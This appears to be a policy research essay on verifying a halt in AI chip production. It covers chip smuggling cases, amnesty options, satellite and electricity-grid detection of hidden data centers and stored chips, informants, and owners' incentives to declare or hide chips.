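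In November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, so suppliers now need a license to sell them American technology. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A census could count the chips Megaspeed still has, but someone would have to trace the others separately.

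The indictment of 8 December connects Megaspeed with the Supermicro case. In the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted technology partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. They have not charged Megaspeed itself. Supermicro says it had blocked Megaspeed from doing business with it since February 2025.

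Epoch AI counted the Megaspeed and Supermicro cases separately because the unnamed buyer in the March indictment appeared to be a company other than Megaspeed, and reports named other suppliers for Megaspeed. If some of Megaspeed's missing chips were in the diverted Supermicro servers, Epoch AI counted them twice. Removing the overlap would reduce the total in known allegations from 282,000 H100e to as few as 171,000. Comparing serial numbers would settle this quickly, but outside researchers don't have them.

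The investigation may also affect the records analysts use to estimate sales. Nvidia has delayed its latest quarterly report while it examines possible export violations and reviews its disclosures, according to The Straits Times. If the review shows only that chips went to different customers than Nvidia thought, analysts would have to correct the national figures but not the world total.

### Why a holder might not declare smuggled chips

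A company in China that bought smuggled chips may have broken no Chinese law, but declaring them could still expose its suppliers. The serial numbers could lead investigators to the server maker, the first buyer and eventually the middlemen. Working from outside, Bloomberg has already traced a rack of restricted Nvidia chips in a Chinese data center back to the manufacturer Gigabyte, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center*.

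The United States could then add the company to the Entity List and charge its managers, who would risk arrest if they travelled. The Chinese government might also hesitate to submit a declaration that supported American accusations. Even an honest government could miss many of the chips, because companies that bought a few hundred each may have had no reason to report them.

The company that sent the chips abroad can either declare only the chips still in its data centers, which reveals the shortfall, or declare every chip it bought and deceive the inspectors. A middleman in Malaysia may therefore have as strong a reason to submit a false declaration as the final owner in China, even though the middleman no longer has the chips.

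### An amnesty for undeclared chips

States could offer an amnesty to owners who declared smuggled chips by a deadline. Owners would register the chips and accept the same inspections as everyone else. In return, the parties would promise not to prosecute them for having the chips, confiscate the chips, or impose trade restrictions because of the declaration. The promise has to cover trade restrictions because, as Megaspeed's listing shows, a government can impose them without proving diversion.

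There are good arguments against an amnesty. It would let companies keep chips that their law-abiding competitors could not buy, and it could weaken prosecutions already under way. If traders expected it, they might rush more chips into China before the deadline. The United States would also give up penalties for violations of its own law, mostly to the benefit of companies in a rival country.

The case for an amnesty is that inspectors need to know where the chips are more than they need to punish the owners. Punishing a company that declares its chips discourages others from declaring theirs. If owners declared half of the 660,000 H100e, inspectors would locate 330,000, enough for three clusters of 100,000.

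A limited amnesty would avoid some of these problems. It could protect people from prosecution for owning smuggled chips but not for lying to export officials or faking an inspection, so the Supermicro prosecutions could continue. It should also cover only chips that were already in the country by a date before the amnesty, so that people would gain nothing by rushing to smuggle in more. Owners could prove this with electricity bills, operating logs or delivery papers.

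Protecting only the owners might not be enough, because owners with close ties to their suppliers would stay silent if the serial numbers led prosecutors to those suppliers. The inspectorate could keep the chipmakers' lists itself and match serial numbers without passing the results to prosecutors. American officials might find this hard to accept, and Chinese companies might not believe that inspectors from a rival state would keep the results secret. A compromise would be to protect middlemen who submitted full records of where they had sent their chips. Those records could help inspectors find owners who had not come forward.

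The parties would also struggle to judge whether the amnesty had worked. Suppose owners declared 400,000 H100e. That would be the full amount if smugglers had moved 400,000 in total, but only a quarter of it if they had moved 1.6 million. Serial numbers would help here too, because inspectors could match each declared chip to an entry in the sales records and then concentrate on the entries that remained.

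Some owners would not declare their chips even if doing so carried no legal risk, because they would want to keep using them without restrictions. After the deadline, rewards for informants could put pressure on these owners. CNAS proposes paying people who report export violations, modelled on an American program for financial fraud under which informants can receive 10–30% of the penalty. An inspectorate could offer similar rewards for reports of undeclared chips, since engineers, electricians and resellers often know where a company's hardware came from or where it is.

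### Smuggling after a halt

In the largest known smuggling cases, smugglers bought new chips through companies that appeared legitimate. A production halt would close this route once server makers and distributors had sold their remaining stock. If production continued without tracking, the route could supply many more chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled capacity tripled from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. If smugglers diverted 3% of the roughly 30 million H100e that the world may add in 2026, they would move another 900,000. Epoch AI does not make this forecast, and it notes that the United States has loosened some controls on paper and that investigators have disrupted several large operations.

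Tracked growth would also close the route if inspectors followed every new server to a declared site and checked that it stayed there. Inspectors would have to do more than accept the buyer's paperwork, as the Supermicro allegations show.

Used chips could still change hands after a halt, and they would probably become more expensive. Events in 2025 provide some evidence of how smugglers respond to scarcity. In April, the United States restricted sales to China of even Nvidia's slowed-down H20. The *Financial Times* found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China before July. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e, and says that chips on the Chinese resale market may cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the United States lifted the restriction.

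The head of ChainSentry, a company that monitors unofficial chip markets, made a similar point to Gerut, saying that export controls had made chips scarce and smuggling them extremely profitable. ChainSentry sells anti-smuggling services, so it has an incentive to describe the problem as serious, but the high resale prices support the claim.

Smuggling in 2025 is only a partial guide to what would happen under a halt. Chips were scarce in China that year, but factories were still supplying the rest of the world, so smugglers could buy new ones elsewhere. After a halt, they would have to buy from owners who were probably using their chips and had few ways to replace them. Prices could rise a great deal while few chips were sold. Good public figures on the ordinary second-hand market are hard to find, so it is difficult to predict how many owners would sell.

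Small companies and failing cloud providers would be the most likely sellers. Owners of smuggled chips might be eager buyers, since Nvidia told Gerut that it provides no service or support for diverted systems. After a halt, a used server might be their only source of spare parts.

Suppose 5% of a frozen stock of 20 million chips changed owners each year, and the parties failed to record 2% of those sales. Inspectors would lose track of 20,000 chips a year, even though the halt had fixed the total number. That is far fewer than Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2025, but it could supply two clusters of 10,000 chips each.

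An inspectorate could reduce these losses by registering sales as well as chips. CNAS suggests requiring companies to notify the US government when they export controlled chips, re-export them or transfer ownership. An agreement could apply the same rule to every sale, including domestic ones, and keep the seller responsible for each chip until the buyer had registered it and an inspector had confirmed its new location. Inspectors could then question the seller if the buyer disappeared.

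## Searching for undeclared data centers and stored chips

Unregistered accelerators are either running or in storage. Searchers have some chance of spotting running chips from outside, because the chips use a lot of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. Stored chips do neither, so a search for them has to rely on documents and human sources.

### What a running data center gives away

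A server with eight H100s has a power rating of 10.2 kW. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that the server uses about 80% of that. A thousand H100s therefore need about 1 MW, as much as 800 average American households, and cooling adds roughly 60% to that.

A data center's cooling equipment is often the easiest part to see from above. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a site with 10,000 H100s, or 10 MW, to have rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though the building itself might cover only 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of them looks unusual.

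Smaller sites look much more ordinary. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container with the kind of air-conditioning units that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

Large data centers also take a long time to build, and satellites can photograph the work as contractors clear land, put up the shell, and install cooling and backup generators. Once the site opens, staff park outside, and permits and company filings may mention it. A smaller site employs fewer people and needs fewer permits, so it leaves less of this evidence.

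### How small a site satellites can find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could find most sites of about 10,000 H100e, mainly from satellite images, if nobody had tried to hide them. Smaller sites would be much harder to detect. The 10,000 figure comes from a small test of a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program recognized every data center above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

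Four misses are weak evidence about small sites. A program that could recognize half of them would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten report how many data centers the program found, but not how many other buildings it mistook for data centers. The United States has 5.9 million commercial buildings, so one mistake per thousand buildings would send inspectors to 5,900 wrong addresses. They acknowledge that their limit depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

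The limit also applies to power, not chips, and newer chips do more computing per watt. By Parshall's figures, one of Nvidia's efficient Blackwell servers needs about 0.66 kW per H100e. At that rate, the computers at a site with 10,000 H100e would need only 6.6 MW, which is below the size at which Clymer's program worked. With 10 MW for its computers, a site could run about 15,000 H100e.

Recognizing a data center in an image is easier than knowing which image to look at. Epoch AI has trouble finding sites below 100 MW, although Clymer's program succeeded at 10 MW. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's explanation that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or existing databases. An inspectorate could find some of these sites by running a program like Clymer's on images of a whole country instead of waiting for leads, but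 then the rate of false alarms would matter a great deal.

Electricity records could help separate real sites from false alarms. A data center draws nearly constant power day and night, unlike most businesses, but many other sites do the same at 10 MW or more. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount, and aluminum smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. A building that looks suspicious in both the images and the electricity records is a much better candidate than one that looks suspicious in only one of them.

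All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that searchers could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although the largest would be difficult to hide. They say that researchers have barely studied concealment and that the uncertainty is large. Their range happens to match the cluster sizes that Barnett gives for training a frontier model.

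Other methods need more access. Aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but a state can refuse to let them in. Sensors that detect vibration or noise from cooling equipment may help with underground sites, but only if someone places them nearby, so they are better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country. Both would be far more useful under an agreement that guaranteed access. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing power without the other side's cooperation.

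### Searching the electricity grid

Parshall examines whether a government could use electricity data to find much smaller sites. The worry is again a training run split among many small groups of chips, or "islands", that exchange updates only occasionally. The smallest island in the analysis has 16 H100s, the registration threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. With cooling, it draws about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households use. Parshall concludes that nobody could run one on a household meter without being noticed.

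An island with its own commercial meter would also stand out. Only about 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, and most businesses use far less power at night. Parshall measures how steady a customer's use is with the load factor, the average load divided by the peak, which is around 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for an island. Only six of 796 sampled buildings that averaged at least 50 kW had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. A computer model of the national building stock includes about 492,000 buildings of that size, almost none with a load factor that high. Inspectors would have about 3,700 buildings to check if the sample is representative, and fewer than ten if the model is right.

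Utilities have already used electricity data to search for hidden sites. Sacramento's utility flagged customers who averaged more than 3.8 kW, a seventh of an island's load, and passed lists to police looking for cannabis growers. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters and looked for gaps. Parshall estimates that growers were stealing power at about 4,000 sites at the peak, using 20–40 kW at each. BC Hydro eventually cut the theft by more than 80%, but this took years, and the remaining theft was equivalent to that of hundreds of sites.

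An island is harder to find behind the meter of a larger customer, such as a factory. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice the extra load if the host used at least five times as much power as the island. Under that assumption, about 235,000 American sites could host a 16-chip island, and inspectors would have to visit some of them at random. The table shows how many visits a year would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one island within two years. In the worst case, small islands can also hide in much larger hosts.

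| Operations in the training run | 16-chip islands needed | Visits a year | Visits a year in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 13 | 24,112 | 39,966 |
| 10^26 | 131 | 2,649 | 6,748 |
| 10^27 | 1,313 | 267 | 804 |

The smallest run needs the most visits because there are the fewest islands to find. Parshall says the workload in many scenarios is of the same order as the roughly 30,000 inspections that the US workplace safety regulator carries out each year. Most scenarios need far fewer visits, but the smallest run needs more than 30,000 a year in the worst case, and raising the chance of finding an island to 99% would take about 53,000.

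The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit even smaller runs, starting at 10^24 operations. If 13 islands can perform 10^25 operations in two years, two islands are enough for 10^24. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them in that time, inspectors would have to visit about 78% of the 235,000 possible hosts, or 91,000 a year. Random visits are therefore a poor way to enforce that limit.

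Inspectors could prove a violation without finding most of the chips. With 131 islands and 2,649 visits a year, they would find about three islands in two years on average, containing only 48 of about 2,100 chips. To find the rest, they would have to question the people involved and follow the purchase records.

The method works better for larger sites because fewer facilities use enough power to mask them. A cluster of 2,048 chips uses 3.3 MW, and Parshall estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites use enough power to mask it. Only about fifty could mask 20,000 chips, which would draw about 32 MW. These include refineries, steel mills and chip factories, and inspectors could visit all of them. Grid data might therefore fill part of the gap that Koopmanschap and Barten leave between 10,000 and 100,000 H100 equivalents.

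However, Parshall's assumptions favor the inspectors. The building data are American, and other countries may have fewer smart meters or more factories that run all night. Parshall trusts the meter readings, sets aside power generated off the grid, and assumes that every visit to a host reveals the island. The main estimates also assume that utilities would notice every island that used more than a fifth of its host's power. A very simple screen that Parshall tried, based on monthly energy use, missed 17–26% of these islands. Allowing for those misses roughly doubles the number of visits. A better screen might miss far fewer, but nobody has measured one yet.

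The assumption about trusted meters matters most for an international agreement. An honest government could use grid data to find private owners who had ignored the rules, which would make its declaration more complete. But foreign inspectors who suspected the government itself would be relying on data from utilities the government controls or regulates. They would need their own meters at important points in the grid, or some other way to check the readings.

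### What outsiders can learn about China

Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia shows how much outsiders can learn about a data center without cooperation. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI applied its usual method there, estimating power from the cooling equipment and then the number of chips from the power.

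1. They bought high-resolution satellite images and studied the cooling equipment on the roofs. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-story buildings, but one zone has few cooling towers, so they excluded it as unlikely to contain powerful AI chips.
2. They calculated how much heat the cooling units on the four remaining buildings could remove. This gave enough capacity for 286 MW of computing equipment.
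3. They looked for signs of operation. One image shows what seems to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In others, fans have colored "ghosts", which appear when something moves while a satellite is taking the picture. Three of the four buildings seemed to be running.
4. They used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips were inside, assuming a four-month delay between sale and installation.

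The result was about 113,000 Ascend chips in operation, with a combined capacity of 81,000 H100e. The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

The images also show that such a project is visible long before it opens. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the start of land clearing to October 2023 and the opening of the first building to June 2025, 20 months later.

But satellite images don't show which chips are inside. The buildings in operation have about 170 MW of computing equipment. If they held H100s instead of Ascends, that would be enough power for around 170,000 H100e, twice the central estimate. Inspectors would have to enter the buildings to find out whether smuggled Nvidia chips had ended up at Horinger.

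The estimate also can't be used to check Huawei's sales figures, because Cottier and Bye used those figures to estimate the chips in the buildings. If Huawei had secretly made more chips than Epoch AI thinks, the images of Horinger would look the same.

Horinger was also built openly. Officials held a ceremony when construction began, Huawei published documents about its servers, and the local government announced when one of the buildings was finished. Epoch AI has searched for AI data centers across China's major hubs and thinks only two of the sites it reviewed are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The study is good evidence that outsiders can roughly measure a large Chinese site once they know about it, but much weaker evidence that they could find one the government wanted to hide.

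### Chips in storage

If production stopped, every chip in a warehouse would still be part of the frozen base. Many would be there for ordinary reasons, such as being kept as spares or waiting for delayed construction. But a state or company could also store chips without declaring them, and none of the methods above would find them. Chips that are switched off use no electricity and need no cooling and hardly any staff. They also take up much less space than a working data center and can be kept in any warehouse.

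Random visits would not help much in finding stored chips. They work against a training run split among 131 sites because inspectors only need to find one of them. If all the stored chips are in one warehouse in a country with 100,000 warehouses, inspectors would have to search 95,000 for a 95% chance of finding it. Large working sites are the easiest to spot from above, but storing chips together does not make them easier to find.

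Searchers therefore need a way to narrow the list. Delivery papers, insurance policies and warehouse leases might show where a buyer sent the missing chips, once serial numbers have identified the chips and the buyer.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". Stored chips strengthen the case for tracking, since a search for data centers would never find them. But tracking has to begin before owners hide the chips, because afterward the records can only show what is missing.

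How much computing power a state could secretly divert is very uncertain. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay the development of superintelligence. In a supplement, they estimate with an 80% interval that China could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of it. If the world total were 50 million H100e, that would be 50,000 to 700,000 H100e. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that both sides are competent. *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post by the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario, adds that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

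Stored chips can't train a model until someone installs them, which gives searchers another chance to find them. At Horinger, Epoch AI assumes that fitting out a finished building with servers takes three months, and going from the start of a building's shell to full operation has taken about two years. An owner who needed a new building would therefore risk detection for much longer than one who already had a suitable building with power and cooling, who might need only three months.

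After that, the time available depends on the number of chips. At the speed Parshall assumes, 10,000 H100s would take about five months to perform 10^26 operations, while 100,000 would take about two weeks. The larger site would be easier to see, but searchers would have to notice it within those two weeks. Epoch AI's page on Horinger lists seven high-resolution images taken over almost three years. An inspectorate relying on satellites to catch chips coming out of storage would need new images of every suitable building every few weeks.

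### Informants

People are the best source of information about stored chips, because someone has to buy, move, guard and eventually install them. People can also help find working data centers. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective and say both have strong precedent. Five of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include protections for whistleblowers.

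News of a large Chinese data center can get out before its chips are installed. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan, who said that the AI company DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data center under construction. That was a commercial project, though, and talking about it was probably less dangerous than exposing a secret government program would be.

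A network of small sites also involves quite a few people. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip island needs a technician's visit about once a year, so a run with 130 islands would keep at least one or two technicians busy. Electricians, internet providers and staff at each host might notice the unusual equipment.

The number of people matters a lot. As a rough illustration, suppose that each person who knows about a hidden site has a 1% chance of reporting it in any year and that they decide independently. The chance of at least one report within a year is:

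*1 − 0.99^n*

where *n* is the number of people who know. With 200 people, it is 87%. With 50, it is 39%, and with five, only 5%. A working data center might have 200 people who know about it, including builders and suppliers, but a locked warehouse might have five. Even over ten years, the chance of a report about the warehouse would be only 39%.

The 1% figure is invented, and the people involved wouldn't decide independently. They may all stay silent if a government threatens them, and if one gets away safely, others may follow. Besides rewards, an inspectorate could offer legal protection and a safe place to live abroad. It could also insist on the right to interview technicians, warehouse managers and former employees without an official in the room. States might well refuse such interviews, especially with military staff.

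Inspectors would also receive false reports from people who were mistaken or wanted a reward, but a tip about stored chips is fairly easy to check if inspectors can reach the building before anyone empties it. A good informant can also supply serial numbers or photographs, which inspectors can compare with sales records before they ask for access.

### What a halt would give the searchers

After a halt, every chip that searchers found would bring them closer to finishing. Suppose that 2.5 million of the world's 50 million H100e are unlocated and that searchers find 500,000 a year. With production halted, 2 million would remain unlocated after a year. If the stock instead grew 2.6-fold that year, with the same invented loss rates as in the first comparison of the three cases, the number unlocated would rise to 2.8 million with tracking (1% of new chips lost) and 6 million without it (5% lost).

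A halt would also make new construction more suspicious. While factories are producing chips, companies regularly open large AI data centers, and searchers have to work out which ones are undeclared. With no new chips to install, few owners would need more cooling towers, so an undeclared building with dense cooling would warrant an immediate inspection. This would help only with sites built or refitted after the halt.

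A halt in chip production would not strengthen the evidence from existing sites. A hidden data center would use as much power and give off as much heat as before, and stored chips would still use no power and give off no heat. Nor would a halt make a government more willing to share its electricity data or let aircraft into its airspace.

The extra time also has a drawback, because better training methods would let a hidden group of chips do more each year. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, about 370 H100e could do three years from now what takes 10,000 today. If an agreement also restricted research, progress would probably be slower. Parshall uses 50% a year for that case, which would raise the number needed to about 3,000 H100e. At about 1 MW per 1,000 H100s, either group would need 3 MW or less, and Clymer's program missed all the test sites in that range.

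## Whether scarcity makes owners declare or hide

Searchers are unlikely to find a small stockpile of chips unless someone tells them where it is, so an accurate count depends heavily on what owners choose to declare. A production halt would make chips scarcer, which would give owners reasons both to hide them and to declare them.

### When hiding pays

Let *p* be the owner's estimate of the chance that nobody will find a hidden chip. Hiding pays when:

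*p × gain from hiding > (1 − p) × loss if caught*

An owner who hides a chip gains only the extra value of a hidden chip over a declared one, because owners can still use chips they declare. The losses from being caught include the fine and the use the owner would have kept by declaring the chip.

Suppose a chip is worth $30,000, about the price of an H100 in 2025. If the owner declares it, the agreement's limits on its use reduce its value to 60% of that. If the owner hides it, the inconvenience of secrecy reduces its value to 80%. If inspectors find the hidden chip, they confiscate it and fine the owner $30,000. Apart from the price, these figures are invented.

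| Case | Gain from hiding | Loss if caught | Hiding pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip worth $30,000 | $6,000 | $48,000 | 89% |
| A halt triples the chip's value | $18,000 | $84,000 | 82% |
| A halt triples the value, and the fine triples too | $18,000 | $144,000 | 89% |
| Chip worth $30,000, but a declared chip keeps only 30% of its value | $15,000 | $39,000 | 72% |
| A halt triples the value, and a declared chip keeps only 30% | $45,000 | $57,000 | 56% |

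Scarcity increases both the gain from hiding a chip and the loss if inspectors confiscate it, because the chip is worth more. If the fine rises in proportion to the chip's value, scarcity doesn't change whether hiding is worthwhile. An agreement should therefore tie fines to the market price, or take two declared chips for every hidden one that inspectors find. In this example, strict limits on declared chips encourage hiding more than a tripling of the price does.

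Stored chips can have a high chance of escaping detection. For the warehouse that five people knew about, the chance was about 60% over ten years, which would make hiding worthwhile only in the last case.

### What owners could lose by declaring

Declaring a chip makes it easier for others to take or destroy. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, parties can respond to dangerous violations by seizing chip clusters, sabotaging them or, as a last resort, attacking them. Scher and colleagues want these powers to deter violations, and they note that chips in known places are easier to disable. A state that leaves the agreement must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or permanently disable all its registered clusters. These provisions also give a state a reason to hide some of its chips.

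A halt makes lost chips harder to replace. While factories are running, a state that loses its chips may be able to buy more. During a halt, it would have to wait for the factories to restart and then perhaps another five months for the first finished chips.

A hidden reserve would also be insurance against the agreement's collapse. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that Kokotajlo and colleagues put the chance that the agreement in their *AI 2040* scenario would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. A government that believed this estimate would have good reason to prepare for a collapse.

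How much a hidden reserve would help a state after the agreement collapsed depends on what happens to the declared chips. In the simplest case, each state could use its declared chips as it liked. If Epoch AI's ownership shares still hold and the world total is 50 million H100e, five American companies own about 35 million and Chinese customers about 2.5 million. A hidden reserve of 500,000 H100e would then add 20% to the Chinese total but less than 2% to the American one, so China would have more to gain from it.

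Any state would value a hidden reserve of chips more if the agreement destroyed declared chips or moved them abroad. *AI 2040* proposes putting Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where they would be vulnerable by design. Friedman objects that such sites would face "use-it-or-lose-it pressures" in a crisis. Chips hidden at home would avoid that problem, so states would have more reason to hide them.

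### Each side expects the other to hide

Even a state that wants to be honest may doubt that others will believe it. Scher and colleagues expect that the "PRC will assume the U.S. is hiding chips" and that the United States will assume the same about China. They think this suspicion could undermine the whole agreement, so they consider voluntary declarations insufficient.

China could reasonably suspect the United States of hiding chips, because the estimates are so uncertain. If China could estimate the American companies' 35 million H100e to within 5%, it still couldn't tell whether the United States was hiding about 1.8 million, roughly 70% of what Chinese customers own. If American officials expected China to assume the worst whatever they declared, they would have less reason to declare everything.

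A halt would stop this margin from growing, but it could also make each side suspect the other of stockpiling chips in the months before it. Barnett warns that states expecting a worldwide ban on advanced AI development might stockpile computing power first, to keep some of it unmonitored. There is little sign that governments have begun doing this. Scher and colleagues think states probably don't yet run large secret AI facilities, though they expect this could change as governments recognize what is at stake.

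States could reduce the suspicion by exchanging information early. Barnett recommends that the United States and China share the locations of their major data centers now. Scher and colleagues suggest annual confidential disclosures of locations and capacities as an early step towards a full agreement. A state that had disclosed a site while chips were still easy to replace would find it hard to leave that site out of a declaration after a halt.

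### Hoarding before earlier restrictions

US export controls give some idea of what buyers do when they expect chips to become scarce. In August 2023, when Chinese companies feared new controls, Data Center Dynamics, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for delivery that year and $4 billion for 2024. The 2023 deliveries included around 100,000 A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls.

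The largest documented case involved Nvidia's slowed-down H20. According to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, the three companies began preparing in 2024 for a restriction on the H20. They asked Nvidia for about a million H20s, roughly a year's supply, to be delivered ideally by the end of May 2025. The restriction came in April, and an executive at one of their suppliers said the companies had known it was coming.

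Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reported at least $16 billion in orders from Chinese companies in the first three months of 2025. One of KrASIA's sources valued the orders at more than $12 billion, but deliveries were much smaller. The source said that several billion dollars' worth arrived before the restriction. A million chips for $12 billion implies a price of $12,000 each. At that price, $4 billion would buy about 330,000 H20s, with a combined capacity of only about 50,000 H100e.

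These companies were hoarding chips but not necessarily hiding them. The purchases were legal, Nvidia recorded them, and journalists found out about them within months. An inspectorate could ask each company to account for what it had bought. Any purchases abroad may have been less visible. KrASIA's sources said Chinese companies were also exploring buying chips outside China and setting up foreign subsidiaries or affiliates.

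Small sellers also reacted to the threat of scarcity. Li (2023) quotes a Chinese dealer who said that news of a possible ban had made everyone reluctant to sell and raised prices by 20–30% in about a week. If sellers held back chips before a halt, inspectors might find many of them in shops and storerooms instead of data centers.

These cases show that companies will spend billions of dollars merely because they expect a restriction. None of the buyers was asked to declare its chips, so we can't tell from these cases how many would have lied.

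### What owners gain by declaring

An owner who stores a chip gives up the rent it could earn. In October 2026, customers paid $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, according to a transaction index cited in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). That comes to about $24,000 a year for a chip rented around the clock, before electricity and other costs. A company that stored 10,000 H100s would give up about $240 million a year in rent, and rents would probably rise after a halt.

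An owner could run hidden chips for its own work, but searchers would then have a better chance of finding them. The owner could switch the chips off at night to look less suspicious, as most businesses do with their equipment. Parshall points out that chips running half the time do half the work, so the owner would need twice as many chips and sites.

Owners can earn income from declared chips only if the agreement lets those chips run. Scher and colleagues would let them run existing AI models. But Barnett notes that if states didn't trust the monitoring, they might as a last resort switch off their chips and let rivals confirm it. Owners would then earn nothing from declared chips either, and would lose one of the best reasons to declare them.

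The need for maintenance gives owners a smaller incentive to declare their chips. At the failure rates used earlier for the frozen base, a hidden fleet of 10,000 running chips would lose about 500 to 2,500 in three years. The owner could set aside some chips for parts, and chips in storage might last longer. Seeking outside repairs would be risky if authorities watched the repair trade for signs of undeclared hardware, as Scher and colleagues propose.

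Scarcity might also lead owners to guard their chips more carefully and keep better records of them. The evidence for this is thin. The dealers in 2023 held on to their stock when prices rose, but nothing suggests that they kept better records of it or would have shown those records to an inspector. Better private records would help inspectors only if owners shared them, either voluntarily or under a court order.

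There is better evidence that buyers will disclose information to get scarce supplies. During the 2026 memory shortage, the three major memory makers asked customers to name the end customers and state order volumes, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). Nvidia similarly used its position to tell cloud companies outside China that at least 51% of their revenue must come from non-Chinese customers, according to Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026).

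But Nvidia and the memory makers could set conditions because they had new products to sell. If production continued with tracking, an inspectorate could do the same by allowing only honest declarers to buy new chips. With the stock of chips growing 2.6-fold a year, an owner barred from buying for two years would lose access to new supply more than five times the size of the starting stock. A halt would end that supply and so remove what may be the strongest reward for honesty.

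The inspectorate could still offer some smaller rewards. It could reserve official repairs and spare parts for registered owners, and replace their failed chips from a pool of confiscated ones. Scher and colleagues also suggest subsidized electricity and security updates that include location-tracking software. These rewards would appeal to businesses that wanted to keep their chips running, but much less to a state that wanted to keep a reserve in a warehouse.

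### States, cloud companies and small owners

A state has the most to gain from hiding chips and the best chance of succeeding. It can order police and customs officials not to investigate. Storing 100,000 H100s would cost about $2.4 billion a year in lost rent, but a great power could afford that if it thought the reserve vital. It may also doubt that anyone would punish it. Barnett writes that leaders might be unwilling to use force against violators, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also enforce the agreement.

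Large cloud companies would have much less reason to hide chips on their own initiative. They make money by renting chips to customers, and their purchases appear in published accounts and suppliers' records. Thousands of employees might notice missing hardware. If such a company did hide chips, it would more likely be on its government's orders. The government could then protect the company from domestic penalties, so foreign inspectors would need a way to penalize the state itself.

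Some small owners may fail to declare their chips because they don't know the rules. Others may fear losing expensive equipment, since even 16 H100s could bring in $384,000 a year in rent. Governments could offer to buy the chips or pay owners to move them into a monitored data center. Scher and colleagues rate such programs as very useful within a country for clusters of about 100 H100e or fewer, but only somewhat useful for checking whether another state is hiding chips. They rate whistleblower programs as somewhat useful for the first purpose and very useful for the second.

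A purchase offer would have to rise with the market price. If a halt tripled the price of chips, few owners would sell at the old price. Scher and colleagues note that the US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public purposes, which might reassure some American owners. Owners of smuggled chips would probably also want an amnesty before they accepted any payment.

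### Sudden and foreseen halts

Advance notice gives buyers time to hoard. The world may add about 30 million H100e in 2026, an average of 2.5 million a month. Suppose that, once people expect a halt, buyers put 5% of new chips where inspectors can't find them. They would hide 125,000 H100e with one month's notice and 750,000 with six. Because factories are limited in how quickly they can raise output, most hoarding would affect who owned the chips and where they were kept more than how many existed. Buyers who couldn't get finished chips might stockpile components instead.

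The October 2023 controls show how a sudden deadline can limit hoarding. The United States first gave companies 30 days before the rules took effect, then told Nvidia that they applied immediately. Fortune (2023) cites a report that Chinese companies had ordered more than $5 billion of chips for 2024. The earlier start date stopped Nvidia from using the remaining weeks to rush some of those deliveries.

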